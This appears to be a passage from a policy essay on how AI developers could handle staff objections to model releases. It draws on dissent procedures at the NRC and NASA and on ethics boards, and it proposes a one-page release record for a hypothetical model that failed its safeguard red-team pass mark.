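Catastrophes are also too rare for a board to judge models by counting them. Suppose one model has a 1% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe and another has a 2% chance. After a year, the board would most likely have seen no catastrophe from either. It would have to rely on warning signs, such as successful attacks on safeguards or agents breaking out of their test environments, and experts would disagree about what those signs meant. That makes it harder for a board to give useful advice, but more important to record what each expert predicted.

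A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but companies keep updating their models and giving them new tools, so a single approval can go out of date within weeks. Trial boards meet repeatedly, and AI reviewers could do the same whenever a company makes a major change, though this works only until the company publishes the weights.

Trial boards already struggle to find experts without ties to the sponsor, and finding independent AI reviewers would be harder because many of the people who understand frontier models work for a developer, own shares in one or hope to work for one. The NRC accepts less than full independence, picking reviewers from its own staff who, as far as possible, had no part in the disputed decision.

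Competition is the best reason not to copy long reviews. A drug company loses sales when it waits, but its rivals also need approval for their drugs. An AI developer that waits has no assurance that its competitors will have to wait too. This is a serious argument against letting every objector delay a release by a month, but a weak one against requiring the CEO to read an objection and reply.

### Objecting before and after a decision at the NRC

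The NRC regulates nuclear power plants, and its staff have one procedure for challenging a draft and another for challenging a settled position. The first is the non-concurrence process. Under NRC (2020) rules, it works like this:

1. An employee who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft fills in a form with her reasons and a proposed alternative. She normally has to try informal discussion first.
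2. Her supervisor reads the form and signs it, adding comments if she has asked for a written evaluation.
3. A coordinator agrees with her on a summary of the dispute. If she wants a written answer, the coordinator explains what the agency did about her objection and why.
4. Everyone whose approval the draft needs receives the completed form, and those who have already approved can change their minds.
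5. A senior manager signs the form to confirm that he considered the objection. Only then, except in rare cases, does the agency issue the document.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a reviewer's non-concurrence form even if she drops her objection. Managers may not blame her for a delay or take her off the list of reviewers to stop her from objecting. If the document she objected to goes to the commissioners who run the agency, her form goes with it. In one paper on reactor inspections, NRC staff told the commissioners that the staff had considered a non-concurrence about how inspectors screen their findings.

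After the NRC has adopted a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion instead. Under the NRC's 2023 rules, a panel reviews the opinion. It normally has three members, including one from a list the employee can suggest. Panel members shouldn't have authority over the employee or consider her motives or qualifications. The panel only advises, and a senior manager makes the decision and must explain it in enough detail for an independent reader to follow.

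A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee whose dissenting opinion is rejected has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, the commissioners. The manager who rejected the opinion must respond to the appeal in writing. Meanwhile, the employee still has to do any work that follows from the decision she opposed. Contractors can file an opinion but can't appeal. The NRC keeps the file for 30 years, and the employee can ask it to publish the file without her name.

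An AI company could use both procedures. The first would suit a tester who sees a draft release decision, and the second would suit an employee who learns of a problem after customers have the model.

### NASA after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven. According to *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), the board that investigated the accident wanted NASA to create an engineering authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA extended the idea beyond the shuttle to all its programmes. Engineers, safety specialists and medical staff now have a chain of command that runs parallel to the project managers' and also ends with the Administrator.

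The senior people in this chain, called Technical Authorities, handle Formal Dissents. At NASA's Goddard centre, they are expected to look for people who may disagree with a decision and try to settle the dispute. If that fails, they guide the dissenter through each appeal and make sure the result is documented. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which describe an earlier version of the procedure, management's written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's permanent record.

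An AI developer that copied these procedures would fund its safety testers from a budget that product executives don't control and let them take concerns directly to the board. It would also give junior testers a senior colleague whose job included helping them object.

The procedure works less well for people whose doubts are hard to explain. NASA requires a dissent to have a clear rationale and rules out "vague or unyielding opposition". The testers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4o update "felt" slightly off might not have met this standard, although they were right. The standard is reasonable for someone who wants a formal ruling, but an AI company should let people record a hunch too.

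A good procedure also does not guarantee a good decision. NASA had had its separate technical chain for years when it launched two astronauts in Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2024. The capsule had thruster failures and returned without the crew. In a letter quoted by The Space Review, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman wrote that "programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds" and created a culture of mistrust.

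A dissenter also has no one left to appeal to when the disagreement is with the person at the top. Flying reported that in July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees sent the interim administrator a letter of formal dissent against "rapid and wasteful changes" dictated by the White House. He was the last step in their chain of appeal. An AI employee who disagrees with the CEO would have the same problem unless she could appeal to the board.

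### What happened to people who used the procedures

NRC staff rarely object formally. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten cases a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions over roughly a decade, 24 of which had received a decision, but did not say how many had changed the agency's position.

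*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) describes interviews in which managers and staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) largely agreed that the agency would keep its formal dissent procedures even if they never changed a decision, because staff deserve a formal answer. They also agreed that the number of cases is a poor measure of success, since it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. More objections could mean that decisions are getting worse or that people are less afraid to object.

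The evidence on how objectors fare is mixed. The NRC's 2014 figures include a survey of people who had filed a differing professional opinion and still worked at the agency. Nine of the 12 replied. All nine said management had heard their views, and eight said they had been treated fairly. But the survey left out everyone who had quit, and they may have had the worst experiences.

People who had used the non-concurrence process were much less happy. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reports an internal survey in which 75% of them said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting, 63% felt excluded from work, and 25% thought they had missed a promotion. Those percentages match six, five and two people out of eight, so the group may have been tiny. Still, the agency's inspector general substantiated several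 of the complaints about poor reviews.

Surveys of the whole workforce measure fear of retaliation more reliably, but not retaliation itself. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that in 2015 only 68% of staff said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20% had heard of someone who had suffered a negative reaction in the previous year. Lochbaum was a critic of the agency at the Union of Concerned Scientists, but the numbers come from the NRC's own study, which also found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years.

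Dissenting employees at AI companies would probably be more exposed than those at the NRC, where most staff are civil servants with some protection against dismissal. Most American tech workers lack that protection. A company that copied the NRC's dissent forms without protecting the employees who fill them in might only make dissenters easier to identify.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21, according to Nuclear News. Non-concurrences used to take 59 business days, and the new target is 11 to 15. Staff now rank each case by its importance to safety, check whether the agency has already settled the question, and work on the case full-time. Two pilot cases took an average of 7.5 business days. At that speed, an objection to Larkfield 3 filed on 12 May would have delayed the release from Monday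 to about the end of the same week.

Two cases are weak evidence, and the pressure for speed came partly from Congress and the White House, which wanted faster licensing. It isn't yet clear whether panels can properly examine difficult disputes in about four weeks, the most the new target allows.

### Ethics boards, auditors and safety cases

An ethics board is one of several review bodies that researchers have proposed for AI developers. In *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023), Jonas Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier say a company setting one up has to decide what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, whether those decisions are binding and what resources it gets.

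A company can ignore a board that only advises, as Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, did in 2022. Its ethics board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, the chief executive announced plans for the drones anyway. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The members were outsiders, so they could quit in public without losing their main jobs. Doing so would be much harder for members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who are leaders inside the company.

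In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett argues for a team independent of senior management that reports directly to the board of directors. It would check whether the company's risk management works, and could take reports from whistleblowers. Such a team could have told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved only one GPT-4 feature, not three. But auditors mainly examine procedures, so they could find that Larkfield's CEO had followed every rule without judging whether 11 successful attacks were too many.

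*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) describes how a developer could make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Independent reviewers could then assess that argument, but people who set out to show that a system is safe may overlook evidence that it isn't. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) suggests that reviewers also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is unsafe. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for training runs include a similar dissent report, but the guidelines don't apply to releases.

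All three proposals could help an objector. None guarantees that her objection reaches the person who decides, but a release record could.

### A one-page release record

The record below combines a pass mark set in advance, as in a trial, with the NRC's written answer and NASA's right of appeal. In this version, Larkfield agreed on the pass mark before testing, which it hadn't done in the original case.

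| Item | Entry for Larkfield 3 |
| --- | --- |
| Release | Through Larkfield's own app from 18 May. Larkfield can withdraw the model. |
| Pass mark, set 20 April | At most 1 success in 200 attacks on the pathogen filter |
| Result, 11 May | 11 successes in 200. Failed. |
| Advice | Release with account monitoring, by three votes to two. The minority wants four weeks to retrain the filter. |
| Members' ties | Two of the five report to the executive whose team built the model. |
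| Objection, in the tester's words | "Outsiders will have more time than I did and will do better. I would withdraw this if a retrained filter met the pass mark." |
| CEO's answer | "The filter failed its test. I am releasing because monitoring should close an account before it gets a useful answer." |
| What would prove the CEO wrong | Any account that gets a useful answer before monitoring closes it |
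| Everyone else consulted | Four agree, three disagree but support the decision, none objects. |
| Appeal | The board's safety committee received this page on 12 May and can order a delay until 15 May. |
| Review | 17 June, by someone who took no part in the decision |
| Copies | The tester, the advisory group and the board. Kept for ten years and available to regulators. |

The row for everyone else consulted includes people who disagree but support the decision, who leave no formal record under NASA's procedure. Three such people might be enough to make a director call with questions. The page identifies people by role because the NRC advises its staff to leave names out of the reasons for an objection.

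Executives could make the record meaningless by writing "risks considered and accepted" in every box. The best protection against this is the row stating what would prove the CEO wrong, because a reviewer can check it a month later. If the CEO writes something that nobody could check, the directors will at least see that. If staff were too frightened to object, the record would be worse than nothing, because their recorded agreement would look like real support.

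A court could order Larkfield to hand over the page, and an opposing lawyer could read "Failed" aloud in court. Missing a pass mark that isn't in Larkfield's published framework would not automatically break California's law, but it could still be damaging evidence. Larkfield's lawyers might therefore advise it to set an easy mark or none. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by limiting how plaintiffs may use such records while keeping them open to regulators. Without that protection, the objection is strong, and some companies will probably prefer to write less.

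Delay is easier to deal with, because most of the page repeats facts Larkfield already has and the appeal fits into the six days between approval and release. The company could also base the length of the wait on how easily it could reverse the decision. If it runs the model on its own servers, it could release on time while a longer appeal continues, and withdraw the model if the tester wins. If it plans to publish the weights, it should finish the appeal first.
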